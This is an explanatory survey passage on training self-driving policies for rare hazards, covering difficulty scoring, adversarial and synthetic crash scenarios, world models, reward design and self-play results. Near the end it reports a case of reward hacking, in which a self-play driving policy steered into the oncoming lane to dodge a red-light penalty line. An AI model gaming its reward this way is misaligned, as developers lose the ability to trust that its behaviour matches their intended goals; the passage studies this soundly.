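Most recorded driving is easy. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of recordings from Waymo's fleet. In about half of them, the Waymo car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect it.

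To find the rest, the researchers trained a network called a difficulty model. Its labels came from Waymo's routine tests, in which short recordings are replayed in simulation with a new planner controlling the car, and engineers investigate what goes wrong. A recording counted as positive if the planner caused a collision or near miss, and as negative otherwise. The training set had 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples. The model's input is a list of numbers rather than the full recording. Another network produces this list from two top-down drawings, one of the Waymo car's path and one of the road and everyone else on it.

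Several planners from different regions produced the labels, so the score should reflect the difficulty of the situation rather than one planner's weaknesses. The results support this, since a new planner that wasn't used for labeling also crashed more often in recordings with higher scores. Scoring a recording takes much less computation than simulating it, which matters for a dataset of more than 14,000 hours, or over five million ten-second segments. About 0.5% of the segments score above 0.85.

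The scores are useful for ranking recordings, but not for measuring risk. A score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of a crash, because simulated crashes are so rare that Bronstein and colleagues discarded the vast majority of the negative examples. If they kept one in 1,000, for example, a score of 0.5 would mean even odds in the training set but odds of 1 to 1,000 in the original data, or a probability of about 0.1%.

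The recordings also contain nothing artificial, and they include a correct response because a human driver or a thoroughly tested planner got through safely. However, the expert may have avoided the danger by slowing down early, in which case the recording doesn't show what to do if the car arrives too fast. The labels also treat a near miss and a severe collision alike, and Bronstein and colleagues suggest adding severity. Selecting difficult recordings therefore gives a policy more practice near danger but doesn't close the value gap, and relying on them too heavily makes the policy worse at easy driving.

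### Records of real crashes

Recordings of crashes would show dangers that drivers failed to avoid in time, but even large fleets have few of them. *World Engine* (2026) describes a Huawei driver-assistance system trained on about 80,000 hours of driving by test fleets and customers. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 1.6 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about six police-reportable crashes over that distance. Even a few dozen crashes, each with a different cause, would help developers investigate failures but would be a small training set.

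Near-crashes are more common than crashes, but a company has to detect them before it can use them. If its cars save camera images only after hard braking or an impact, it will collect many late reactions but miss drivers who eased off early and those who never realized how close they came to a cyclist. Dashcam videos that people post online are biased toward spectacular crashes, and a single camera provides less information than a self-driving car's sensors.

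Developers can use a crash recording to reconstruct where everyone was, but because it shows the wrong response, they have to replace the driver's last few seconds with a better path, as ADAPS does for simulated accidents. Takeovers avoid this problem because a person corrects the self-driving car's mistake on the spot. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions TakeVLA, a method that trains on takeovers. However, takeovers happen only when the person notices the danger, and nobody can be sure that the car would have crashed without them.

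Companies also use known failures to decide what to record next. According to *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), product managers typically study a failure and ask a data team to collect and label similar situations. This often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario, and collecting dangerous situations is itself risky.

### Changing the traffic until the car crashes

An adversarial scenario makes a crash likely by changing what other road users do. A developer starts with a recorded scene. A search program then moves another vehicle onto a slightly different path and simulates how the driving policy being tested reacts. The program keeps the changes that bring the policy closer to a crash and repeats the process.

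If a crash were the only goal, the program could steer every surrounding vehicle straight into the car. Developers therefore also penalize implausible traffic. In a simple version, the program looks for the scenario s with the highest value of

log P(crash | s) + λ × log P(s)

P(crash | s) is the probability that the policy crashes in the scenario, P(s) is the probability of such traffic, and λ sets the weight given to plausibility. With λ = 1, the best scenario has the highest product of the two probabilities.

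Suppose another car cuts in at one of three distances. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Gap when the other car cuts in | Probability of this cut-in | Chance that the policy crashes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 15 m | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 30 m | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The program chooses the 15-meter case, which is dangerous enough to expose a weakness and common enough to matter. It would choose the 5-meter case if λ were below about 0.38, and the 30-meter case if λ were above about 1.67. Developers set this balance between how dangerous and how common a case is by hand, and it determines which dangerous situations the policy trains on.

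Developers also have to check that a safe response exists. Suppose the car ahead is 10 m/s slower than the tested car, which takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 × 0.5 = 5 meters before the braking starts and by another 10²/(2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 meters until the speeds match. Braking therefore prevents a crash only if the starting gap is more than about 13.3 meters. A 15-meter gap is enough, but a 5-meter gap is unsuitable unless the tested car can swerve.

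In a scene where a crash is unavoidable, imitation learning has no crash-free path to copy. In reinforcement learning, a flat crash penalty is the same whatever the car does at the last second, so it gives the policy no incentive to brake. The policy may instead learn to stay far away from any car that could cut in. These scenes are more useful with the speed-dependent penalties described earlier.

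*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) changes the paths of one or more vehicles within physical limits and simulates the laser scans the tested car would receive. It uses black-box search, in which the program tries a change, observes the result and chooses the next change without access to the driving system's inner workings. This works with almost any driving system but can require many simulations. KING (2022) uses the equations of vehicle motion to calculate which small changes bring a collision closer.

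Physical limits alone don't make traffic plausible, since a real car can physically swerve into oncoming traffic for no reason. STRIVE, the method in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), therefore uses a traffic model learned from recordings. The model describes each vehicle's behavior with a set of numbers and rates how likely that behavior is. STRIVE searches for likely behavior that leads to a collision, then searches for a path that would have avoided it. If it finds one, the scenario is solvable. The collisions it found include cars turning in front of the car the tested planner was driving or pulling into oncoming traffic.

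Without the learned traffic model, the scenarios contained more unrealistic driving and were harder to solve. This is reasonable evidence that the model helps, although one measure of realism was the traffic model's own rating, which favors scenarios optimized to score well on it.

A solvable scenario can still be unfair if avoiding the crash requires knowing what will happen next. A search program can use the other car's movements two seconds ahead, so it may find a path on which the tested car brakes before the danger is visible. A policy trained to copy that path has no visible cue for the braking and could learn to brake at random moments. A stricter check would allow the avoiding path to differ from normal driving only after the danger becomes visible.

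### Turning ordinary drives into photorealistic hazards

Many adversarial methods work with simplified scenes, so their scenarios lack the camera images that newer driving networks need. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, produce such images from ordinary recordings in which nothing dangerous happened:

1. Reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions, so that software can move individual vehicles and draw the view from new positions.
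2. Choose a point that the recording car reaches 5 to 15 seconds later.
3. Take another vehicle from the scene and plan a drivable path that brings it to the same point at the same time. If there is no such path, leave it standing as an obstacle.
4. Plan a safe response for the recording car, which either brakes or steers around the other vehicle and returns to its route.
5. Reject the scene if a moving vehicle is coming head-on and no steering path avoids it.
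6. Draw the camera images, repair visible flaws with an image-generating network, and discard scenes that still look wrong.

The researchers made 1,060 attempts on 53 streets. In 979 of them, the program found a path that led to a collision course. The researchers selected 259 of these for variety. Of those, 188 passed the quality checks, and the researchers used 100 for training. Each accepted scene took about 20 minutes of computing time, including its share of the reconstruction.

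In this method, a path-planning program decides the correct response. Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that the program doesn't consider passenger comfort, human driving style or the full physics of the vehicle. The developers also set the response to begin about 25 meters before the conflict point for steering and 15 meters for braking. A network trained on these scenes therefore learns the developers' view of a good emergency maneuver, which may differ from what a skilled driver would do.

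They trained two existing driving networks, UniAD and SparseDrive, on a mix of the dangerous scenes and 100 ordinary ones. They then measured collisions in 2,000 simulated runs of each version on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that puts the car on a collision course.

| Version | Oncoming vehicle | Stationary vehicle | Vehicle from the side | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
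| UniAD, trained on the new scenes | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, extra paths but no new training | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, extra paths and new training | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by 46.5% in relative terms, while UniAD barely improved. Their different designs may explain this. SparseDrive bases its plans on a fixed set of typical paths, and the researchers added nine evasive ones from the new scenes, for a total of 27. UniAD has no such set and had to learn evasive driving entirely by adjusting its existing network. Theocharous and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis because they did not test it separately. The extra paths cannot be the sole cause, since adding them without training made SparseDrive worse.

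SparseDrive's improvement is substantial but may be smaller than reported. The researchers did not train a version with the extra paths on ordinary scenes alone, so some of the gain may simply come from more training. They also kept the version from the second of five training rounds because it did best in closed loop. NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they report, and if they used it to choose that version, the final figure is somewhat too favorable.

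However, SparseDrive did worse on standard recordings of ordinary driving. The distance between its predicted position and the human driver's after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 meters, and predicted collisions rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. These are open-loop results, so they don't prove that the car would drive worse, but they suggest that the network may have learned to swerve or brake when it doesn't need to.

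### Building scenes from observed failures

CriticalScenes creates dangerous situations without first testing which ones a policy handles badly. Developers can make better use of their effort by testing the policy, generating scenes similar to its failures, training it on those scenes and testing it again.

In CorrectAD, a general-purpose AI model examines each case in which the planned path leads to a collision, describes a likely cause, such as poor visibility in rain, and requests suitable training data. The system then finds similar traffic layouts in existing recordings, and a video generator produces new camera images for them. A human driver got through each of these layouts safely, so the driver's path can presumably serve as the correct response. Because the layouts come from real drives, the method varies the appearance of a scene more than the danger in it.

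After three rounds, UniAD's predicted collision rate in open loop fell from 0.31% to 0.19% on a public dataset. Retrieving existing recordings without generating new ones lowered the rate only to 0.28%. With another planner, VAD, the rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%. Ma and colleagues also claim a 27% reduction in collisions on a larger in-house dataset, but their main results for that dataset cover only path accuracy. The average path error fell from 0.85 to 0.62 meters, also a 27% reduction, so the collision claim needs clearer evidence.

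*World Engine* also starts from failures, but it changes the traffic too. It ran a trained policy on about 50,000 recorded scenes and found 5,340 in which the policy would have hit something or left the road. It then reconstructed these scenes in three dimensions and used a traffic model to generate variations in which other road users are more aggressive or hesitant. Developers can steer this model toward near-collisions while keeping vehicles on plausible paths. The policy tries different actions and receives rewards for safety, progress and comfort, so what it learns to do depends on the reward function rather than on correct responses written by a program.

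In a closed-loop test on 288 difficult scenes, varying the traffic alone modestly raised the average driving score, from 0.673 to 0.701 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers report that the full method achieves as much as about 14 times more ordinary training data would. They extrapolated that figure from datasets at most twice as large as the one they started from.

For Huawei's much larger system, they report that simulated collisions fell by up to 45.5% in more than 10,000 scenarios, and that a test car drove 200 kilometers on real roads without a human having to take over. The simulation result is more informative, although 45.5% is the best case. The road test, like SafetyNet's in San Francisco, is too short to provide much evidence about the crash rate.

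Both methods start with recordings, so they can find only failures that occur in those recordings. Luo and colleagues choose a danger themselves and insert it into a reconstructed street. In their main example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They vary how soon the car would reach the pedestrian, from 1.1 to 2 seconds after the pedestrian becomes visible, and divide this range into four levels of difficulty. After each training round, they measure how often the policy fails at each level and generate new scenes in proportion to those rates. If the failure rates were 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, a batch of 400 would contain 240, 120, 32 and 8 scenes at the respective levels.

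A rule-based program supplies the correct response. It slows the car before it reaches the parked vehicle, brakes after the pedestrian appears, waits and then continues. In the hardest cases, the car can avoid a crash only if it slows before the pedestrian is visible. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car that is 1.1 seconds from a pedestrian can stop in time only if it is traveling at less than 7.2 m/s, or about 16 miles per hour.

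The trained policies learned to slow down before the parked vehicle much better than they learned to brake after the pedestrian appeared. Training raised ReCogDrive's open-loop collision-free rate from 39.0% to 76.5%, mostly because the policy slowed down before reaching the parked vehicle. Its score for braking in response to the pedestrian rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. A developer who looked only at the collision-free rate would miss that the policy still reacts poorly to the pedestrian.

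Open-loop gains also proved unreliable. Another policy, AutoVLA, more than doubled its collision-free rate in open loop, but when it controlled the simulated car, its pedestrian collision rate rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. Two more rounds of closed-loop training cut the rate to 12.3%.

Luo and colleagues then tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original policy passed safely in one of five attempts, and the version trained in open loop passed in four. The version with additional closed-loop training, which had done best in simulation, passed in two. Five attempts are too few to establish a ranking. If the original and open-loop versions were equally good, chance would favor the open-loop version by at least this much about one time in ten. Still, the reversal is a reason not to choose between policies on simulated results alone.

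### Generating hazards with world models

A world model that generates camera images from a car's actions could in principle produce any hazard without a reconstructed street. But world models also learn from recordings of safe driving, which don't show what happens when a car drives into a barrier. comma.ai's model, described earlier, can generate the way back to a human driver's path, a kind of driving that recordings show well.

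In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues report that an earlier world model did not follow their instruction to steer off the road and generated a safe outcome instead. This error is particularly harmful in training, because the policy would learn that dangerous steering has no consequences.

ReSim supplements real driving data with bad driving from the CARLA simulator, where a program chose the steering and speed at random. The final training set had about 4 million clips of real driving from the web, 85,000 clips with precise records of the car's movements, and 88,000 clips from CARLA (about 2% of the total), which include both competent and random driving. People who compared videos of dangerous actions preferred ReSim's to those of other models, both for realism and for following the commanded path. Adding the simulator data also made the model follow ordinary driving paths more accurately.

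These results show that a small amount of simulated bad driving can make a world model respond to dangerous commands, but not that the crashes it generates are physically accurate. The crashes in the training data came from the CARLA simulator, so the model can learn only the crash physics that CARLA's programmers built in, even if the surroundings look like a real street.

Yang and colleagues also trained a second network to rate the generated videos. It learned from CARLA's infraction score, which deducts points for collisions, driving too slowly and other faults. The network can rate scenes that look real, but its criteria still come from the people who wrote CARLA's scoring rules.

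Companies make broader claims for their own world models. In *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, the robotaxi company Pony.ai describes a development from virtual training grounds to a "self-improving physical AI engine." This describes the company's aims but does not measure how accurately the model depicts a crash or how much it improves driving.

### How often to show danger

A realistic scene with a correct response can still harm training if it appears too often. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in 10,000 on real roads, but from behind half the vans in the training data. Just before the pedestrian appears, the scenes with and without one look identical, but the correct path comes to a stop in the first case and continues at 9 m/s in the second. A network that minimizes squared error would predict the average of 4.5 m/s at every van. If the training data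 matched the real frequency, it would predict almost exactly 9 m/s.

Luo and colleagues counteract this with paired scenes. For each scene with a pedestrian, they generate another that is identical except that nobody steps out. To measure the effect of the pairs, they trained a version of ReCogDrive without them. Its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its progress score in the scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224 because it had learned to brake regardless of what was there. A third policy, LAW, had a collision-free rate of 96.7% before any of this training because it hardly moved.

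A policy learns from the pairs to distinguish a visible pedestrian from an empty road, but half of the vans still hide someone, which doesn't match how often this happens in real traffic. The rule-based program also slows down in both scenes of a pair. This may explain why ReCogDrive's score for progress past harmless vans fell from 0.884 to 0.733 after training. Whether that caution is worth the delay depends on how often pedestrians really step out and how bad it would be to hit one.

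Developers can correct for excessive frequency with weights. Bronstein and colleagues describe a version for recordings that they divided into ten equally large groups by difficulty. If the program draws a share q of its training examples from one group, each example from it gets the weight

w = 1/(10 × q)

If half of the examples come from the most difficult group, q is 0.5 and the weight is 0.2. Each difficult example then counts a fifth as much, which cancels the effect of showing it five times as often. The policy trains on more varied difficult situations, but together they have no more influence than in the original data. Developers can also make a partial correction by raising w to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weight is about 0.45, and difficult situations keep some of their extra influence.

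Showing a model dangerous scenes five times as often, without correcting for it, has the same effect as counting errors in those scenes five times as heavily. Fully correcting for the extra scenes is right only if an error in a difficult situation is no worse than one on an empty road. Developers can therefore use the sampling rate to express how bad a crash is, but it is easier to overlook than a penalty because it looks like a choice about data.

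Developers often choose the mixture of artificial and ordinary data by trial. World Engine's developers combined one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones for Huawei's system, and they also penalized the policy for moving too far from its original behavior. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, warn that adding all available artificial data often makes a policy worse. Their system, AutoScale, sorts scenes into groups, measures how well the policy drives in each, and adjusts how many artificial scenes to add from each group. It repeats this process to maximize a driving score on a separate set of scenes. Developers therefore again have to decide how heavily to count a collision compared with slow progress, and the amount of danger in the training data depends on that decision.

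## Training in simulation against a written reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores whatever the policy does in simulation, including crashes that no driver recorded, so nobody has to supply the correct response to a dangerous scene. Some developers combine this training with demonstrations, and others use none.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, describe BC-SAC, a method from Waymo. The name joins behavior cloning (BC) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy π learns to maximize

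E[Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ × E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected total reward when the policy drives in simulation. R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The second term, behavior cloning, is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the human driver's action, averaged over the recorded situations. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts.

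Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a ten-second recording and calculate the steering and acceleration that would have produced the driver's path.
2. Place a simulated car in the recorded scene and let the policy drive it while everyone else moves as recorded.
3. Score each moment with the reward function.
4. Train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward that follows each action.
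5. Adjust the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly. SAC adds a bonus for randomness, so that the policy keeps trying different actions.
6. After every eight rounds of reward training, adjust the policy once toward the human drivers' actions.

The imitation term covers only situations in the recordings. In other situations, the policy's behavior depends only on the critic's ratings and what the network carries over from similar situations. In ordinary driving, the reward is zero for any action that keeps the car well clear of other vehicles and the road edge. The critic therefore rates many actions about equally, and the imitation term determines which of them the policy favors.

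If a recorded situation is also dangerous, both terms apply and λ settles the conflict. Suppose that the human drivers always continued in some situation, and that the critic expects a total reward of −1 for continuing and −0.2 for braking. If the policy brakes with probability p, and we leave out the bonus for randomness, its score is

−0.2p − (1 − p) + λ × log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1 − λ/0.8, or at p = 0 if λ is 0.8 or more. With λ = 0.08, the policy brakes 90% of the time. With λ = 0.4, it brakes half the time. When λ is 0.8 or more, it always copies the drivers.

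### What the reward penalizes

Lu and colleagues' reward is the sum of two terms, with all distances in meters:

R(collision) = min(d − 1, 0)

R(off-road) = −1 − e, with a lower limit of −2 and an upper limit of 0

Here d is the gap to the nearest vehicle, and e is how far the car is beyond the road edge, so e is negative when the car is on the road. The 1 in each formula is the default safety margin. The values below are calculated from these formulas, before any weighting.

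| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| At least 1 m from the nearest vehicle and the road edge | 0 |
| 0.4 m from another vehicle | −0.6 |
| In contact with another vehicle | −1 |
| On the road, 0.4 m from the edge | −0.6 |
| Exactly at the edge | −1 |
| 1 m or more beyond the edge | −2 |

Leaving the road can thus cost twice as much per step as a collision, at any speed.

Neither term rewards progress. A parked car that nobody hits scores 0, the highest possible total, so in Knox and colleagues' test driving could not score better than parking at any crash rate. The car moves because the imitation term favors moving. Other developers write the trade-off between safety and progress into the reward, but here it depends on λ. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose this balance heuristically.

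The discount factor also limits what the car can learn from the reward. Lu and colleagues set it at 0.92 per step. If the simulation runs at the recordings' rate of 15 steps per second, a penalty counts for 0.92¹⁵ ≈ 29% of its value when it is one second away, and about 2% when it is three seconds away. The car can therefore learn to avoid an imminent collision from the reward, but it has to learn to slow down early mainly from the demonstrations.

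### Results on difficult driving

The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues ranked the recordings by difficulty, using Bronstein and colleagues' model, and compared BC-SAC with plain behavior cloning, SAC with the reward alone, and MGAIL, which is closed-loop imitation without a reward. In MGAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving, and the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable.

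The table shows the share of ten-second test drives in which the car hit something or left the road, after training on the hardest 10% of recordings. Route progress is the distance the car covered along the route, compared with the human driver's.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all driving | Route progress, all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
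| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest drives, closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) had 27% fewer failures than behavior cloning, and BC-SAC had 55% fewer. MGAIL exposes the policy to the results of its own errors but never penalizes a crash, so the comparison suggests that practice in recovering and BC-SAC's crash penalty each account for part of the improvement. The split is rough because MGAIL and BC-SAC also differ in other ways.

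On all test driving, MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC, but by no more than the typical variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less distance, which gives a car fewer chances to fail, but this probably doesn't explain its advantage on the hardest drives. If we divide each failure rate by the method's route progress, BC-SAC's rate is still about 32% below MGAIL's.

The results for SAC support the idea that reward and imitation help in different situations. SAC beat behavior cloning on the hardest 1% of drives but did much worse on ordinary driving. Training on all recordings gave the same pattern. On the hardest drives, the failure rate was 5.29% for SAC and 9.74% for behavior cloning, while on all driving it was 6.66% for SAC and 4.35% for behavior cloning. SAC also failed more often on all driving than on the hardest 10%. This may be partly because the test sets come from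 different datasets, but SAC's slow driving is another likely cause. In one example, it slowed down in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind.

Lu and colleagues also varied the reward and the weights, using a tenth of the difficult recordings:

- Penalties that grow with closeness led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or departure from the road.
- Small safety margins helped.
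- Roughly balanced weights for collisions and leaving the road worked best, as did a balance between imitation and reward.
- A small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance without greatly increasing failures, but a large one made performance worse.

The first result supports Abouelazm and colleagues' case for continuous penalties.

### Crashes with traffic that cannot react

Lu and colleagues then sorted 80 failures from the difficult test sets by cause. The counts describe the kinds of failure each method had but don't measure how often it failed.

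| Cause | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something while passing | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Moved into another lane and collided | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by replayed traffic after departing from the recorded drive | 15 | 6 |

BC-SAC had fewer failures of the kinds its reward penalizes most directly, such as clipping and leaving the road. Its most common failure was a collision caused by replayed traffic. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so if the simulated car brakes where the human driver kept going, the vehicle behind doesn't slow down. Without these collisions, the failure rate on the hardest drives would be about 1.6% for BC-SAC (25/40 × 2.59%) and 3.6% for MGAIL (34/40 × 4.21%), if the sampled failures are typical.

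A car that brakes for no reason is partly responsible when another car hits it from behind, but replay makes such cases impossible to judge fairly. Replay can also give a policy a reason not to brake, because the other vehicles in training never brake for the policy's car. The seven collisions in another lane are more clearly BC-SAC's fault, and MGAIL had no collisions of that kind.

An earlier method, presented in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020), first trains separate policies to imitate different driving styles, such as aggressive and timid. The reward is used only to train another policy to switch between them. It deducts a little at every step until the car arrives and an extremely large amount for a collision. Such a large penalty can make a policy that learns from scratch stand still, but this policy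 can only choose between styles that people have demonstrated. In two simulators, the combination was safer and more efficient than any single style. However, the car cannot perform an emergency maneuver that is missing from all the demonstrated styles.

### When the driver could see more than the car

Recordings can also lack the right response because people and cars perceive different things. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The human driver could see far ahead and had no reason to slow down, so even a larger set of clear-weather recordings would not show the caution the car needs.

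A car that can see only 4 meters ahead must stay below about 4.5 m/s, or 10 miles per hour, to stop within that distance, assuming it takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². At 20 miles per hour, it needs 11 meters, so a policy that copies a driver going at that speed will hit a stationary obstacle that appears at the edge of its view.

To study this, Grislain and colleagues limited what a simulated car could perceive. In some tests, it could see only 4 or 6 meters. In others, its estimate of its own position was off by several meters, or other vehicles disappeared from view at random. They compared behavior cloning with a combination of cloning and reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for each step in a collision and −1 for each step off the road. The table shows the share of test drives with at least one such event.

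| What the car perceives | Collisions, cloning | Collisions, with penalty | Off-road, cloning | Off-road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recorded scene | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Circle of 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Circle of 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Inaccurate own position | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Vehicles missing at random | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

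The penalty helped the car stay on the road, especially with a 4-meter view, but it only slightly reduced the number of drives with a collision, and more than a fifth of drives still had one. The policy did learn some behavior that the recordings lacked, such as braking hard when another vehicle came into view.

The results are weaker evidence that differences in perception cause the failures, because the penalty reduced collisions about as much when the car received the full recorded scene as when its perception was restricted. Grislain and colleagues point out that even the full scene differs from what a driver perceives; it has no sound, for example. But the improvement could also come from closed-loop practice or simply from penalizing crashes, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

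### Self-play without demonstrations

In self-play, a policy trains among copies of itself, so the surrounding traffic reacts to what it does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way at Apple, without any recordings of human driving, and described it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 simple worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It costs under $8,000, based on the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometers.

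Early in training, the cars leave their lanes and crash, so the policy can learn to recover from mistakes without artificial disturbances. As the policy improves, most of the data becomes uneventful driving. The training program then discards moments in which the action turned out about as well as the critic predicted, around 80% of the total. In tests with a smaller computing budget, training without this filter produced a worse policy.

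The value gap remains, and the developers fill it with the reward. The table lists the reward's largest terms, where v is speed in meters per second. Each simulated road user gets its own weights, which produces a mix of cautious and reckless drivers. The last column gives the weights for cautious driving.

| Event | Range in training | Cautious driving |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | 1 |
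| Collision | between −0.1v and −3 − 0.1v | −3 − 0.1v |
| Leaving the road | 0 to −3 | −3 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | 0 to −1 | −1 |

For a cautious driver, the reward subtracts 3.2 points for a collision at 5 miles per hour and 3.9 points for one at 20. The penalty rises by about a fifth, while the kinetic energy is 16 times as high. Without the smaller terms in the reward, a car on single-destination trips that crashed at 20 miles per hour once for every four arrivals would score about the same as a car that stayed parked.

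The trained cars crashed far less often than the indifference point, which does not predict the crash rate. In a long test where every car ran the same policy, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents, which included any collision or departure from the road. But every car had the cautious weights, and the researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion. The result therefore applies to careful, nearly identical drivers, and we can't compare it directly with human crash rates.

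Tests among other kinds of traffic are more informative. Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues defined one based on progress, collisions and departures from the road. The policy had a collision in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that five of these collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, simulated traffic swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision. This is good evidence that a policy doesn't need recorded driving to learn to avoid crashes in simulation. However, this policy received positions and maps as data and did not have to interpret camera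 images.

The developers also specified some knowledge by hand outside the reward. Up to 5% of the simulated drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason, so the policy learns not to rely on others behaving well. Red lights last at most ten seconds in training because the reward is discounted, which makes the rest of a trip worth less the longer the car waits. If the rest of a trip is worth 4 points, GIGAFLOW's discount of 0.999 per 0.3-second step lowers that value by 0.13 points over a ten-second wait, but by 1.3 over two minutes, which is more than the penalty for running the light. Despite training only on short lights, the policy waited at longer ones in the benchmarks.

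Later projects extend this approach. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, rewards and goals, whereas GIGAFLOW's pedestrians move like very small vehicles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a network to drive from sensor data, using DAgger with a GIGAFLOW-style policy as the expert. On the HUGSIM benchmark, this network scored 14.6 points higher than one trained by behavior cloning and 3.1 points higher than one trained with DAgger on a single car at a time.

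### A policy that drove around the red light

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried GIGAFLOW's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a car. Their better-performing designs scored about 30 on CARLA's standard test routes, against GIGAFLOW's 93. The comparison doesn't refute the original result, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on one graphics processor instead of eight. The most capable one, a Transformer (the design common in language models), trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW.

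Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations by the Transformer policy. In about 16% of them, the car steered into the oncoming lane, then drove past the light and through the intersection. The training program represented each red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection and penalized cars for crossing the line. It had no line across the oncoming lane, so driving there avoided the penalty. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way the developers did not intend.

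The other 84% occurred because training and the test defined a violation differently. The training penalty applied if the car touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light changes after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the intersection.

A larger penalty would not have prevented the detour, because the penalty never applied. Sisask and colleagues propose adding a separate penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red. GIGAFLOW's developers seem to have modeled red lights in much the same way as Sisask and colleagues did, but GIGAFLOW's policy rarely ran them, so the loophole does not always lead to the same behavior.

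In their data, the size of the penalty for hitting the road border mattered only up to a certain level. Each simulated driver had its own weight for this penalty. Drivers with very low weights left the road more often, but there was no further improvement above a weight of 0.25, which is also the reward for reaching a waypoint. Once the penalty is at least as large as that reward, a driver has little to gain from hitting the border.

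In 49% of collisions between vehicles, one of the vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with about 19% expected in random pairs. The other driver's weight made little difference. A careful policy's safety therefore still depends on how careful other drivers are, which is another reason to treat GIGAFLOW's 3 million kilometers among cautious copies of the policy as a favorable case.

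### Benchmark scores as training targets

Developers can avoid designing a reward by training on a benchmark's score, which already combines rules about collisions, progress and comfort. The policy then learns the benchmark's priorities, which vary between benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle. nuPlan's score ignores red lights, penalizes hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light when the way is clear can raise the score.

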